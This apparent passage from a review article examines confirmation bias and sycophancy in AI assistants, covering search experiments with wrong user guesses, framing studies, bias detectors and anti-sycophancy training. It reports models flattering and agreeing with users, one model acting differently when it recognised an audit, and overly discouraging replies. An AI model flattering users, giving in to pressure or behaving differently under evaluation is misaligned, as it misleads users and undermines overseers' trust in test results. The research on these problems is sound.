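| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 25% |
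| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% | 0% |

The two GPT models mostly failed to find the counter-evidence. When Sol opened it, the model never followed the user's wrong guess. Qwen3-Next usually found the evidence but often didn't open it. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku opened it nearly as often as they did without the wrong guess, but still gave more wrong answers. Even without a guess from the user, MiniMax chose the wrong name in 23% of the trials in which it opened evidence for the right one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 had no detectable loss of accuracy. Xiao and Yu excluded Fable 5 because of missing replies.

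The queries help to explain the GPT results. The wrong candidate's name appeared in 14% of Luna's queries when the user offered no guess and in 79% when the user offered one. The share rose from 15% to 68% for Sol, but only from 16% to 29% for Opus 5. The search tool matched keywords, so a query with Corvane's name mostly returned documents about Corvane. Looking up the suggested name is a positive test, like the ones people tend to choose in Wason's puzzle. It failed here because the documents about Corvane agreed with one another and gave no sign of a rival. Xiao and Yu can't say how much of the effect came from a preference for the user's answer and how much from keyword matching. A commercial search engine that also matches meaning might have returned both names.

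Repeating the user's guess in the query helps when the guess is right. A correct guess raised Luna's accuracy by 30.5 points, while a wrong one lowered it by 43.5 points. So Luna gives more correct answers on average with the guess than without it if users' guesses are right more than about 59% of the time. But Luna does worst when the guess is wrong, and people who ask an assistant to check something want to find out when they are wrong.

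These worlds are much simpler than the web, where pages are longer, contradict each other in subtler ways and often leave it unclear who is right. The snippets also revealed some of the evidence, so a model that didn't open a document may still have seen part of its contents. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often commercial assistants go wrong, but the method shows which step failed, unlike a score for final answers alone.

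### Telling a model to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu then tried two extra instructions on six of the models, again with a wrong guess from the user. The first was to search for evidence against the model's leading hypothesis before answering. The second was to open at least one source for each candidate the model had seen. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with no extra instruction.

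| Model | Search against the hypothesis: opened counter-evidence | Accuracy | Read both sides: opened counter-evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

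One added sentence recovered nearly all of Sol's lost accuracy. The instruction to read both sides helped Sol less, probably because it covered only candidates the model had already encountered, which often didn't include the right one.

Opening more counter-evidence did not always make answers more accurate. MiniMax opened more of it and became less accurate, whereas GLM-5 opened hardly any more and improved by 30 points. GLM-5 had declined to choose in 22% of these trials, so part of its gain may have come from choosing an answer. MiniMax may sometimes have already favoured the right name, so searching against its leading hypothesis would have turned up support for the wrong one. Xiao and Yu call these tests exploratory, and an instruction that works for one model may not work for another.

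Models can also favour hypotheses of their own. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave eleven models a version of Wason's number puzzle. Each model played 80 games of up to 45 rounds, guessing the hidden rule and testing one triple of numbers in each round. For every 100 triples that fitted its current guess, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed 66 that did not. The other models that reasoned at length before answering proposed 14 to 36. In Wason's experiment, the figure was 24 for people whose first announced rule was wrong and 179 for those who got it right first time.

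Models that tried to break their guesses more often tended to find the rule more often. But other factors also mattered, since lengthy reasoning raised the success rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B from 33% to 41% even though the model then proposed fewer triples that broke its guess. Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two instructions adapted from research on people. One was to make the next triple the opposite of the last in some respect, and the other was to look for two complementary rules at once. They report that average success rose from 42% to 56%, which matches the results for the six models that reasoned at length. For the five without lengthy reasoning, average success rose from 19% to 25% with the first instruction and fell to 13% with the second.

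### How wording changes answers without a search

Early chatbots tended to agree with their users. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five of these chatbots 333 opinionated statements adapted from tweets. The chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, though the ratio for individual chatbots ranged from 1.6 to 6.2. In *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, Sun and Kok (2024) found that adding biased statements to questions with known answers made GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two other models less accurate.

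Newer models respond less to a stated opinion but still follow instructions to take a side. In *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026), six models answered yes-or-no questions on ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle. Each prompt began with the user's opinion. When the prompt then only asked a question, the answers matched the opinion 47% to 57% of the time, depending on the model, where 50% would mean no influence. When the prompt also asked the model to focus on evidence for or against the opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered in line with that instruction 59% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 84%. Setting three of the models to reason for longer made little difference.

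A model that lists counterarguments on request is doing what the user wants, but following the instruction is a fault when it leads the model to answer a factual question wrongly. When asked whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, the models followed the instruction 75% of the time. The instruction pointed towards the true answer in half of these prompts, so the models must have followed it in at least half of the prompts where it pointed away from the true answer. Some justified their answers with triangles on curved surfaces, where the angles add up to a different total.

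A stated opinion mattered little here, but a tentative wrong guess made the GPT models' answers much worse in the invented worlds. This may be because models learned a lot about gravity and abortion in training but nothing about the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. If so, a user's starting point matters most on obscure or recent questions, which are the ones people most need an assistant to look up. No experiment has compared the two situations with the same models.

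Even a neutral earlier message can sometimes change a model's answer. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight models from the 2024 generation on nine biases with 24,300 prompts. The models made each decision with no earlier message, after a neutral message, and after a message that displayed a human bias. For the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the average strength of bias, on a scale with a maximum of 1, was 0.35 with no earlier message, 0.44 after a neutral one and 0.40 after a biased one.

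Six of the eight models were more biased after a biased message than after none, but this was mostly an effect of having any earlier message. The biased content itself often reduced that effect. A user's bias didn't tend to produce the same bias in the model, and the content hardly affected anchoring and confirmation bias. These results are a strong reason to include a neutral message in such experiments. Xiao and Yu didn't include one when they tested wrong guesses, but correct guesses generally raised accuracy, so the content of the guess must have mattered there.

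A question can also steer a model without stating an opinion. In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) wrote 54,756 questions about 756 situations in law, finance, medicine and robotics, varying the wording but keeping the facts of each situation the same. In one situation, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed. The model was asked versions such as "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" A model that says yes to both gets one of them wrong. Some versions also drew attention to a detail that supported the wrong category, such as the person's dissatisfaction with the shop.

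Nine openly available models could be accurate on average and still almost never answer every version of a question correctly. That standard is very strict because each situation with yes-or-no questions had at least 54 versions. If a model got each version right 95% of the time and its errors were unrelated, it would get all 54 right only 6% of the time. The errors show an effect of framing only if they favour the suggested answer. Kim and colleagues distinguish this problem from sycophancy, so an assistant trained to flatter less could still have it.

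### Remembered politics, existing plans and prestigious papers

The starting point can also come from an earlier conversation. ChatGPT can store details about a user in its memory, and users can write custom instructions that apply to every chat. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) used both features to give GPT-4o, a model from 2024, four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters in the United States, without naming a party. In new chats, they asked eight questions on other subjects, such as how to improve America.

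ChatGPT suggested securing the border and imposing term limits on Congress when its custom instructions contained Republican opinions, and electoral reform and investment in clean energy when they contained Democratic ones. Its answers about recent scientific developments and the effects of climate change were similar in both cases. The researchers asked most questions only once per set-up, so some of the differences may be chance. Their measure of shared vocabulary doesn't settle the matter, because the two Republican versions (memory and custom instructions) had an average overlap of 0.23, about the same as the 0.24 between the Republican and Democratic versions.

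Assistants may also favour whatever is already in place. *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (University of Waterloo, 2026) describes a study that tested 11 models with more than 7,500 queries on climate-related subjects, including cars, recipes and home heating. When asked whether to proceed with a plan, the models answered yes 70% of the time if the plan already existed and 34% of the time if it was new. Some preference for existing plans is reasonable, because stopping one has costs and its problems are better known. But with a gap this large, two councils could get opposite advice about similar bus lanes because one asked whether to keep its lane and the other asked whether to add one.

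The models also recommended electric cars more often to a user from Norway, where they are common, than to one from Canada. In both cases, electric cars made up a smaller share of the recommendations than of the country's car sales. Sales figures don't show which car is best for a particular buyer, so this is better evidence that the models lag behind the market than that they give bad advice.

An assistant may favour prestigious sources whatever the user believes. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, asked eight models to pick the best of ten computer-science papers for each of 250 questions. They then swapped details such as authors, journals and citation counts between prestigious and obscure papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged. This changed 39% of the picks overall, and 22% to 27%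 for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

Only 41% of those changes went to a more prestigious paper, and some of the changes may be ordinary variation, since models can give different answers to the same prompt. In a separate test, the researchers gave middling papers impressive details. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked those papers slightly less often than they would by chance.

Telling the models to ignore fame and citation counts had mixed results. The share of picks that changed rose by about four points for the three commercial models combined and fell for most of the others. A stronger instruction to judge only the abstract reduced the share of changed picks across all eight models from 44% to 31%. It cut the share of explanations that mentioned prestige much further, from 32% to 8%, so someone who read only the explanations would have overestimated the improvement.

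## Can a system detect that a user's search or judgement is biased?

No system yet seems able to detect reliably that a user's search or judgement is biased. Language models can often recognise a question that assumes its answer, but people may have good reasons for asking one. Sensors that record sweating, blood flow or eye movements have done barely better than chance. Researchers also cannot be sure which users were biased, so they test their detectors on substitutes, such as whether a text matches its reader's views.

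### What counts as a biased search

Suppose someone asks an assistant why phone bans in schools don't work, which schools have given them up, and what the best arguments against them are. All three questions lean against bans, perhaps because the person opposes them and wants support. But the same chat log could come from a pupil who has to argue against bans in a debate, a head teacher who favours a ban and is playing devil's advocate, or a researcher who has already read the case for bans.

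A system can tell these people apart only if it knows what each person believed beforehand, why they are asking and what evidence exists. The head teacher's questions can't be a sign of confirmation bias, because they go against the head teacher's own view. The pupil's assignment explains why their questions are slanted. If most good studies had found that bans make no difference, even a fair search would lean that way. Collecting one side's arguments needn't distort a person's judgement if they remember that they have heard only one side.

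An experimenter can arrange to have most of the information needed to detect bias. When Sharma, Liao and Xiao calculated confirmatory querying, they knew each person's opinion, task and available documents. An assistant in daily use would have to ask or guess. Averages over many users are safer than judgements about individuals, because some of the innocent reasons for a slant cancel out. Gulati and colleagues proposed a comparison for Sam, a reader who believes in a dietary supplement. It accounts for the evidence, but not for the possibility that Sam is being paid to write an advertisement.

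Asking people whether they are biased is not a reliable way to find out. Boonprakong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias-Aware Systems*, call the lack of a reliable ground truth a major difficulty, since people may answer to look good or hide an unpopular opinion. They may also be unaware of their biases. Boonprakong (2025), in *Quantifying and Understanding the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Human-Computer Interaction*, adds that biases do not appear in every person or every situation. Researchers therefore can't label everyone as biased just because they were shown something that usually provokes a bias.

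### Queries, rephrasing and reading time

The stance of a query is the easiest signal to record, and language models can label it in bulk. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, to label 25,000 messages from 11,000 real conversations about health. About 23% of the messages that asked about treatments contained leading questions, and 88 of 100 sampled labels were correct. A newer model would probably do better. But even a correct label doesn't establish what the patient believes, because a patient who asks whether antibiotics will clear up their sinusitis may only be repeating what a doctor told them.

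A system can't reliably infer a user's belief from their query, because Leung and Urminsky found that the two were only weakly related. If it assumed that everyone who searches for the risks of caffeine thinks caffeine is harmful, it would often be wrong.

Search logs that show no bias are also hard to interpret. Ji and colleagues describe a study by Suzuki and Yamamoto in which the logs showed no sign of confirmation bias, because participants mostly typed neutral queries and spent similar amounts of time reading each side. Ji and colleagues treat this as a weakness of search logs. The logs may have missed a bias, but the participants may also have searched fairly, and ruling that out means assuming in advance that they were biased.

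Rephrasing a question after an unwelcome answer might suggest that the user is fishing for a better one. But Wei and colleagues, whose work Ji and colleagues cite, saw people repeat and reword their questions, raise their voices and change their pronunciation when a voice assistant made ordinary errors. Doubting an unexpected answer can also be sensible. Suppose a user is 90% sure of something, with good reason, and the assistant gets 80% of such yes-or-no questions right. If the assistant disagrees, the probability that the user is right is still

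(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

so it is reasonable to ask again. A better test would compare how often the user rephrases after welcome and unwelcome answers of the same quality. The calculation would justify part of that difference too, and someone would have to judge the quality of the answers.

Reading time is an even less certain guide to bias, because studies disagree about whether people spend longer on views they share. Researchers often assume that they do, and an eye-tracking study by Marquart, which Boonprakong and colleagues review, found this for online news. Taber and Lodge found that people spent longer on arguments against their views, and Sülflow and colleagues found no difference. Ji and colleagues point out that people may linger on an opposing view to criticise it. The set-up may also matter, because Marquart let people move freely around the page, while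 studies that show one item at a time have tended to find that people read opposing views for longer.

In Sharma, Liao and Xiao's experiment, chat users spent longer on replies that agreed with them. A detector that treated longer reading time as a sign of agreement would misjudge people in a setting like Taber and Lodge's, where participants spent longer on arguments they disagreed with. Clicks are little help in chat, since most users open few links or none.

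### Memory and voice

A recall test relies on people's tendency to remember what fits their beliefs. An assistant could give a balanced reply about phone bans and later ask the user to list the arguments. Someone who remembers three arguments against bans and one in favour may have paid more attention to the arguments against. But they may have known those three already, or the assistant may have put them first. Ji and colleagues note that recall also depends on language skills and working memory, and that the tests may be too coarse to detect a bias. Recall tests would also interrupt the conversation.

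Voice assistants could record pitch, speed and emphasis. Ji and colleagues give the example of a user who asks, in a high and sceptical tone, whether climate change is REALLY happening, and suggest that this may indicate confirmation bias. The tone might instead express alarm after seeing news of a flood, or the user might be stressing a word because the device misheard the question the first time. Even if the tone does reveal disbelief, the user could still weigh the answer fairly. Ji and colleagues' 2024 review found no studies that had used people's voices to measure cognitive bias, so there were no accuracy figures to report.

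### How well do language models label bias?

Language models can also look for subtler features of a text. In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) tested whether six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, could find passages in news articles that might trigger a bias in a reader. Two trained annotators had marked nine kinds of trigger in 50 articles, such as a claim repeated until it sounds true or an expert's credentials used in place of evidence. Fettach then reviewed the labels and settled disagreements.

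The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds, and has a maximum of 1. With ten worked examples in the prompt, the models scored 0.64 to 0.69 at naming the triggers in each article. The two annotators scored 0.745 against each other, so the models look almost as good as people at this task.

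But some triggers are so common that a system can score well without reading the articles. The illusory truth trigger, a repeated claim, occurs in 45 of the 50 articles. Based on the published counts, a rule that assigns the four most common triggers to every article would score 0.59, which matches or beats four of the six models when they were given no examples. Even the best model with examples closed only about three fifths of the gap between this rule's score and the agreement between the annotators.

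Pointing to the right passages was much harder. The best model scored 0.22, compared with 0.50 between the annotators. The models often reacted to obvious cues. Of the passages they marked for authority bias that no annotator had marked for anything, 59% contained a term such as "expert" or "study", compared with 26% of random passages of the same length. In one article, all six models marked a sentence that only cited a public health agency as the source of a fact. The models had one-line definitions of the triggers, while the annotators had a full codebook, so better instructions might help.

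Even a model with a perfect score on this test couldn't identify a biased reader. Fettach and De Bie left out confirmation bias because it depends on what the reader already believes, so it can't be detected from a passage alone. A chat provides a little more evidence, since users sometimes state their beliefs.

*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) reports much higher accuracy. It used a language model to label appeals to cognitive biases in persuasive comments by covert AI agents, and two annotators accepted 94.7% and 96.0% of the labels in a sample of 400. However, the annotators were correcting the model's labels instead of labelling the comments from scratch, so those labels may have anchored them and inflated the agreement. Annotators in *Cognitive Bias Detection Using Advanced Prompt Engineering* (2025), a test of a prompted model, also judged a model's answers. The annotators in Fettach and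 De Bie's study worked independently and agreed only moderately, but their task may also have been harder.

Tests on artificial messages can be misleading too. Weerasekara and colleagues had a jury of three models identify the bias in each made-up user message without being told the answer. They rewrote failed messages up to three times and kept only those whose bias the jury recognised, so the jury was bound to succeed on the final set. Bias may be harder to detect in real users' messages, which aren't written to display it or screened for clarity.

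Classifiers can run on real conversations, but their accuracy on rare problems is hard to check. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used Claude models to look for signs that conversations might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. One person rated 50 conversations on seven features, giving 350 ratings to compare with the models'. The study found only a handful of cases where the harm had actually happened, and none involved distorted value judgements. Without confirmed examples, nobody can tell what share of real cases a classifier catches.

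Predicting people's choices does not get around the problem, since the models that Pilli and Nallur tested made little use of what people wrote.

### Can brain signals or sweat reveal a bias?

Some researchers measure physiological signals because these don't depend on what people are willing to report. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the brain's electrical activity, which analysts often divide into frequency bands. Activity in the theta band, about 4 to 8 cycles per second, is associated with memory and emotion, among other things. Skin conductance measures how easily a small current passes through the skin. It rises when people sweat, so a wristband can use it to track arousal. But excitement, annoyance and mental effort can all raise arousal, so researchers can't identify the cause from the reading alone.

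In two experiments, Boonprakong and colleagues measured skin conductance and eye movements, and estimated blood oxygen in the front of the brain by shining near-infrared light into the forehead. In the first experiment, 33 people looked at texts and images about four political topics. They spent longer on texts that opposed their views, and their skin conductance spiked more often. However, each item followed the last without a pause, so a reaction to one could carry over into the next. Longer reading also leaves more time for spikes.

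The second experiment had 31 participants, who read 62 statements on eight topics and rested for 15 seconds after each one. They spent an average of 12.92 seconds on statements that opposed their views and 12.35 seconds on statements that agreed with them, a difference of less than 5%. They did not look at more points per second when reading opposing statements, so eye tracking provided no information beyond reading time. Average skin conductance was higher for opposing statements, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.0502).

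Blood oxygen did not differ overall. It was higher for opposing statements among people with little interest in the topic, but that comparison included only 17 people. With three body signals and nine time windows to compare, the researchers had 27 tests for each group of participants, so we should expect one or two significant results by chance.

Boonprakong and colleagues then trained several classifiers on the combined measurements to predict whether a statement agreed with the reader's views. The best was right 55.27% of the time, compared with 50.04% for guessing. Predicting agreement is also different from detecting whether the reader judged the statement unfairly.

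The participants also nearly all held the same views. On climate change, for example, 28 believed humans were mainly responsible and one did not. The opposing statements were therefore mostly the same for everyone, and the extra time could be explained if those statements were harder to read. Boonprakong's thesis nevertheless describes changes in blood oxygen as reliable indicators of bias, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

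Studies also differ on the direction of the effect. Ploger and colleagues found slightly higher skin conductance when people watched videos that challenged their views, though the difference was not significant. Minas and colleagues studied team discussions and found higher skin conductance when people saw information that supported their views. Both results are plausible, since contradiction can make people uncomfortable and support can excite them, so a rise in arousal could mean either. To interpret it, a system would need information about what the person believes and which side the text takes, and with that information the sensor would add little.

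Brain measurements have also produced mixed results. Westen and colleagues found more activity when people processed information that went against their political views, while Moravec and colleagues found more when people judged headlines that supported their beliefs. The two studies used different instruments and tasks, so both findings may be right, but neither provides a general sign of bias.

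In the newest of these experiments, *Escaping the Filter Bubble* (Krämer, Hienert and colleagues, 2026), eight people searched German news about immigration for eight minutes while wearing EEG electrodes. An eye tracker recorded which sentences they read, and afterwards they rated their agreement with the ones they had looked at longest. Only five produced usable data. Theta activity was 0.72 standard deviations higher for sentences they agreed with, but the 95% interval ran from −0.32 to 1.73, which includes zero.

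Krämer and colleagues report an evidence ratio of 7.8, which they interpret as favouring a difference over no difference. The ratio appears to support a weaker claim, that a positive effect is more likely than a negative one, because they put the probability of a positive effect at 0.89, and 0.89 to 0.11 is about 8 to 1. The experiment measured agreement with sentences that people had already read, which is different from selective exposure because someone who reads both sides will still agree with one more than the other.

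In Ji and colleagues' pilot study of spoken search, seven participants wore an EEG headset and a wristband while they listened to search results on 12 topics. The researchers compared a topic participants had rated as easy, Antarctic exploration, with one they had rated as hard, the registration of freight ships. Brain activity rose earlier for the hard topic, and skin conductance rose over time. Ji and colleagues say they did not manipulate bias, so the pilot tested difficulty. It suggests that sensors can pick up physiological changes while people listen, but a bias detector trained on such signals might flag anyone struggling with a complicated answer.

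### How often would an alarm be right?

Even a fairly accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms if bias were uncommon. Suppose 10% of the turns in users' conversations are biased, and a detector flags 80% of the biased turns (its sensitivity) and passes 80% of the unbiased ones (its specificity). Out of 1,000 turns, it would flag 80 of the 100 biased turns and 180 of the 900 unbiased ones. Only 80 of its 260 alarms, or about 31%, would be correct.

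The table shows how this share changes with the detector's accuracy, assuming equal sensitivity and specificity. The first row uses roughly the accuracy that Boonprakong and colleagues' classifier reached on its easier question.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Alarms that are right if 5% of turns are biased | If 10% are biased | If 25% are biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 6% | 12% | 29% |
| 80% | 17% | 31% | 57% |
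| 90% | 32% | 50% | 75% |
| 95% | 50% | 68% | 86% |

Nobody knows which column applies to real conversations, because measuring the true rate would require ground truth that researchers lack. The share of treatment messages with leading questions, 23%, can't substitute for that rate, since many of those questions may not have reflected bias.

Waiting for several alarms would help less than it might seem, because the detector's errors would not be independent. With 80% sensitivity and specificity, an alarm multiplies the odds of bias by four. If the errors were independent, and a person were either biased throughout a conversation or not at all, two alarms would raise the probability of bias from 10% to 64%, and three would raise it to 88%. But the pupil preparing for a debate would trigger an alarm with every question, always for the same innocent reason, and would end up looking almost certainly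 biased. Asking why they want the information could help more than waiting for further alarms.

### Privacy, consent and who sees the label

To meet the standard for calling a search biased, a system would need a record of what users already believed about politics, health and many other subjects. It might also need to store their reasons for asking. Making the detector fairer therefore means collecting more sensitive information, and users who don't want their opinions stored have to accept more mistakes.

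Physiological data also raise privacy and security problems. Ji and colleagues warn that EEG can expose thoughts and emotions, and note that other researchers have built login systems that recognise people by their brain's response to certain stimuli. They suggest that experimenters avoid collecting or storing responses to similar stimuli, because those recordings could be used like a stolen password. Consumer headbands and earbuds with EEG sensors already exist, so these risks may extend beyond the laboratory.

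Consent is simpler in an experiment, where people sign a form and wear the sensors for an hour, than in everyday use. Krämer and colleagues imagine a chatbot that detects selective exposure as it happens and offers other views. They acknowledge that doing this without people's consent could feel coercive, and they want designers to explain how and why the content changes. Users who agreed only to "personalisation" would be unlikely to realise that software was assessing how well they reason.

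A detector's average accuracy can hide large differences between people. Ji and colleagues note that age, health and past experience all affect the body's signals, so a system may need calibrating for each person. They ask for particular care with neurodivergent people and people with brain injuries. A detector that relies on tone of voice could also be less accurate for people speaking a second language. Whether a bias appears at all also varies. In Boonprakong's research on news reading, the strength of confirmation bias depended on people's tendency to think things through, their interest in the topic and the design of the task, among other things.

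The harm from a wrong label depends on who sees it. If the assistant tells only the pupil that their questions about phone bans are one-sided, the pupil can ignore it. But if a teacher or employer receives a report that someone reasons poorly, that person may never learn of it or have a chance to explain. A company could also use the labels to find out what each user wants to hear. Boonprakong and colleagues warn that systems built to reduce bias could instead reinforce people's beliefs and spread propaganda. They cite Cambridge Analytica, which inferred people's attitudes from social media data to influence their opinions.

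Many of these risks come from labelling the person as biased. An assistant can avoid doing this by commenting on the question instead. For example, it could point out that "Why don't phone bans work?" assumes that the bans don't work, and keep no record of the remark. The user can check the remark by rereading the question, and it is true whether they are biased or preparing for a debate.

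## Does changing what the assistant says reduce bias?

Developers can make an assistant much less sycophantic by changing how it answers, but there is less evidence that this improves users' judgment. Most tests score only the model's replies. The remedies also have side effects. An assistant that stops giving in to users may also ignore good evidence, and one that gives every side equal room can make a settled question look open.

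Suppose a parent writes, "I'm convinced that sugar makes my son hyperactive." Controlled trials in which neither parents nor children knew who had eaten sugar have generally found that sugar doesn't affect children's behaviour, though many parents believe it does. A good reply would explain this and suggest what else might have excited the boy, such as being at a birthday party when he ate the sugar.

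### Training and instructing models

To make a model less sycophantic, developers can train it to keep a correct answer under pressure or instruct it not to flatter. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Cheng and colleagues compared advice from earlier models with advice from people, the models endorsed the user's behaviour about 88% of the time and people 39%.

Anthropic has since reported that Claude Sonnet 5, a model from June 2026, was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. It also gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

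Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes how the company audits its models' behaviour. One model probes the new model in about 4,100 simulated sessions, often by playing the user, and another scores the replies on several dozen traits. Anthropic acknowledges that simulated scenarios may not unfold like real ones, and that the audit has limited coverage of very long conversations and languages other than English.

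Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for the newer Mythos 5.2. Anthropic gave little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so real users may get more or less flattery than the simulated ones.

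Independent tests give mixed evidence on whether language models are becoming less sycophantic. *Ask Don’t Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, found GPT-5 much less sycophantic than GPT-4o. But Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes a Stanford study of how known weaknesses of language models have changed over the years. Almost half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but sycophancy was one of three that grew worse. Both findings could be right, because the first study compares particular models on one set of prompts and the second follows a longer trend.

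Training an assistant for other goals can work against efforts to reduce bias. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief.

The main danger of training a model against sycophancy is that it will also resist valid corrections. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* by challenging a model's answers to questions. If an answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?", and the desired response was to keep the original answer. If an answer was wrong, the model received a note with evidence for the right one, and the desired response was to switch to it.

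Before the extra training, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, abandoned an average of 70.5% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after seeing evidence. The table shows the percentage-point changes in these rates after training only to resist pressure and after training to both resist pressure and follow evidence.

| Type of question | Resist pressure: right answers abandoned | Resist pressure: wrong answers corrected | Both goals: right answers abandoned | Both goals: wrong answers corrected |
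|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Little-known facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Checking claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematical problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

When checking claims, the model trained only to resist pressure gave in less often but lost most of its ability to learn from evidence. Training it both to resist pressure and to learn from evidence avoided that loss, but made it give in more often on mathematical problems. Three other small models trained for both goals still showed a trade-off between them on one to three of the four types of question. The notes given as evidence always supported the right answer, so a model that believed any note would have scored well at learning from evidence.

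Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (*Pressure, What Pressure?*, 2026) also separated the two abilities. They trained models with separate rewards for resisting pressure, staying faithful to the supplied context, keeping a consistent position, not agreeing too readily and being factually correct. The training reduced sycophancy in all five models. Sycophancy fell by up to 17 points on an outside test in which users hint at an answer, a form of pressure absent from the training.

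Instructing a model is easier than training it, but the effects are less predictable. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, cites a Georgia Tech simulation in which telling a model not to simply agree cut replies that endorsed delusions by 73.8%. However, *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) reports that plain instructions against sycophancy can backfire, whereas asking the model to consider the opposite assumption reduced sycophancy to near zero. Developers may be able to make such behavior permanent through training. Jhaveri and colleagues told models to look for opposites or complementary rules, then trained them to behave the same way without the instruction. The trained models also showed less confirmation bias in a different discovery task.

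### Turning a claim into a question

An assistant can also restate the user's claim as a neutral question and answer that. "I'm convinced that sugar makes my son hyperactive" becomes "Does sugar make children hyperactive?", which contains no opinion for the model to agree with.

Dubois and colleagues started with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and wrote 11 versions of each. Some versions asked the question, while others asserted an answer with different degrees of certainty. Two language models rated the sycophancy of replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 15. Questions produced almost no sycophancy. Plain statements produced more, statements with "I believe" produced more still, and statements with "I am convinced" produced the most.

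The researchers then compared three remedies for prompts that were not questions. Telling the model to answer "without being sycophantic" reduced the odds of a higher sycophancy score by about 46%, going by the coefficients of their statistical model. Having the model restate the claim as a question before answering reduced them by about 62%. When a second model restated the claim and passed only the question to the first, the odds fell by about 81%. The choice of model mattered about as much as this last remedy: the odds were nearly five times as high with GPT-4o as with GPT-5.

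These figures probably overstate the benefit to users. The median score was only 1, so many replies were hardly sycophantic in the first place. The scale also counted agreement with the user's preferences, and a model that isn't given those preferences can agree with them only by chance. None of the questions had a single correct answer, so the study can't show that restating made replies more accurate.

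Restating a question can also remove useful information. If the parent had added that the boy reacts only to one brand of sweets, a general question about children and sugar would drop the most informative detail. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic restating may subtly change what the user meant, and that some people want reassurance rather than an assessment. Their one-step instruction reduces the risk of changing the meaning because the model begins its reply with the restated question, so the user can correct it.

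The instruction also left existing questions unchanged, so "Why does sugar make children hyperactive?" and "Why is renewable energy inefficient?" would keep their assumptions. Even a neutral yes-or-no question can narrow a search. In Xiao and Yu's invented worlds, assistants that searched for the name the user had suggested often missed the right one. "Did Maren Corvane write the Tannerholt Meridian Tables?" keeps the suggested name in the search, whereas "Who wrote them?" does not.

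### Personas and debates

Another remedy is to present several positions in the reply, sometimes through invented characters. In *ConSearcher*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a search assistant for online communities such as Reddit. It collects comments relevant to the user's interests and groups similar ones. A version of GPT-4 then turns each group into a character with a name, age and background. For example, someone asking about digital education could hear from a simulated primary school teacher. Other characters represent people seeking information and suggest questions the user might want to ask.

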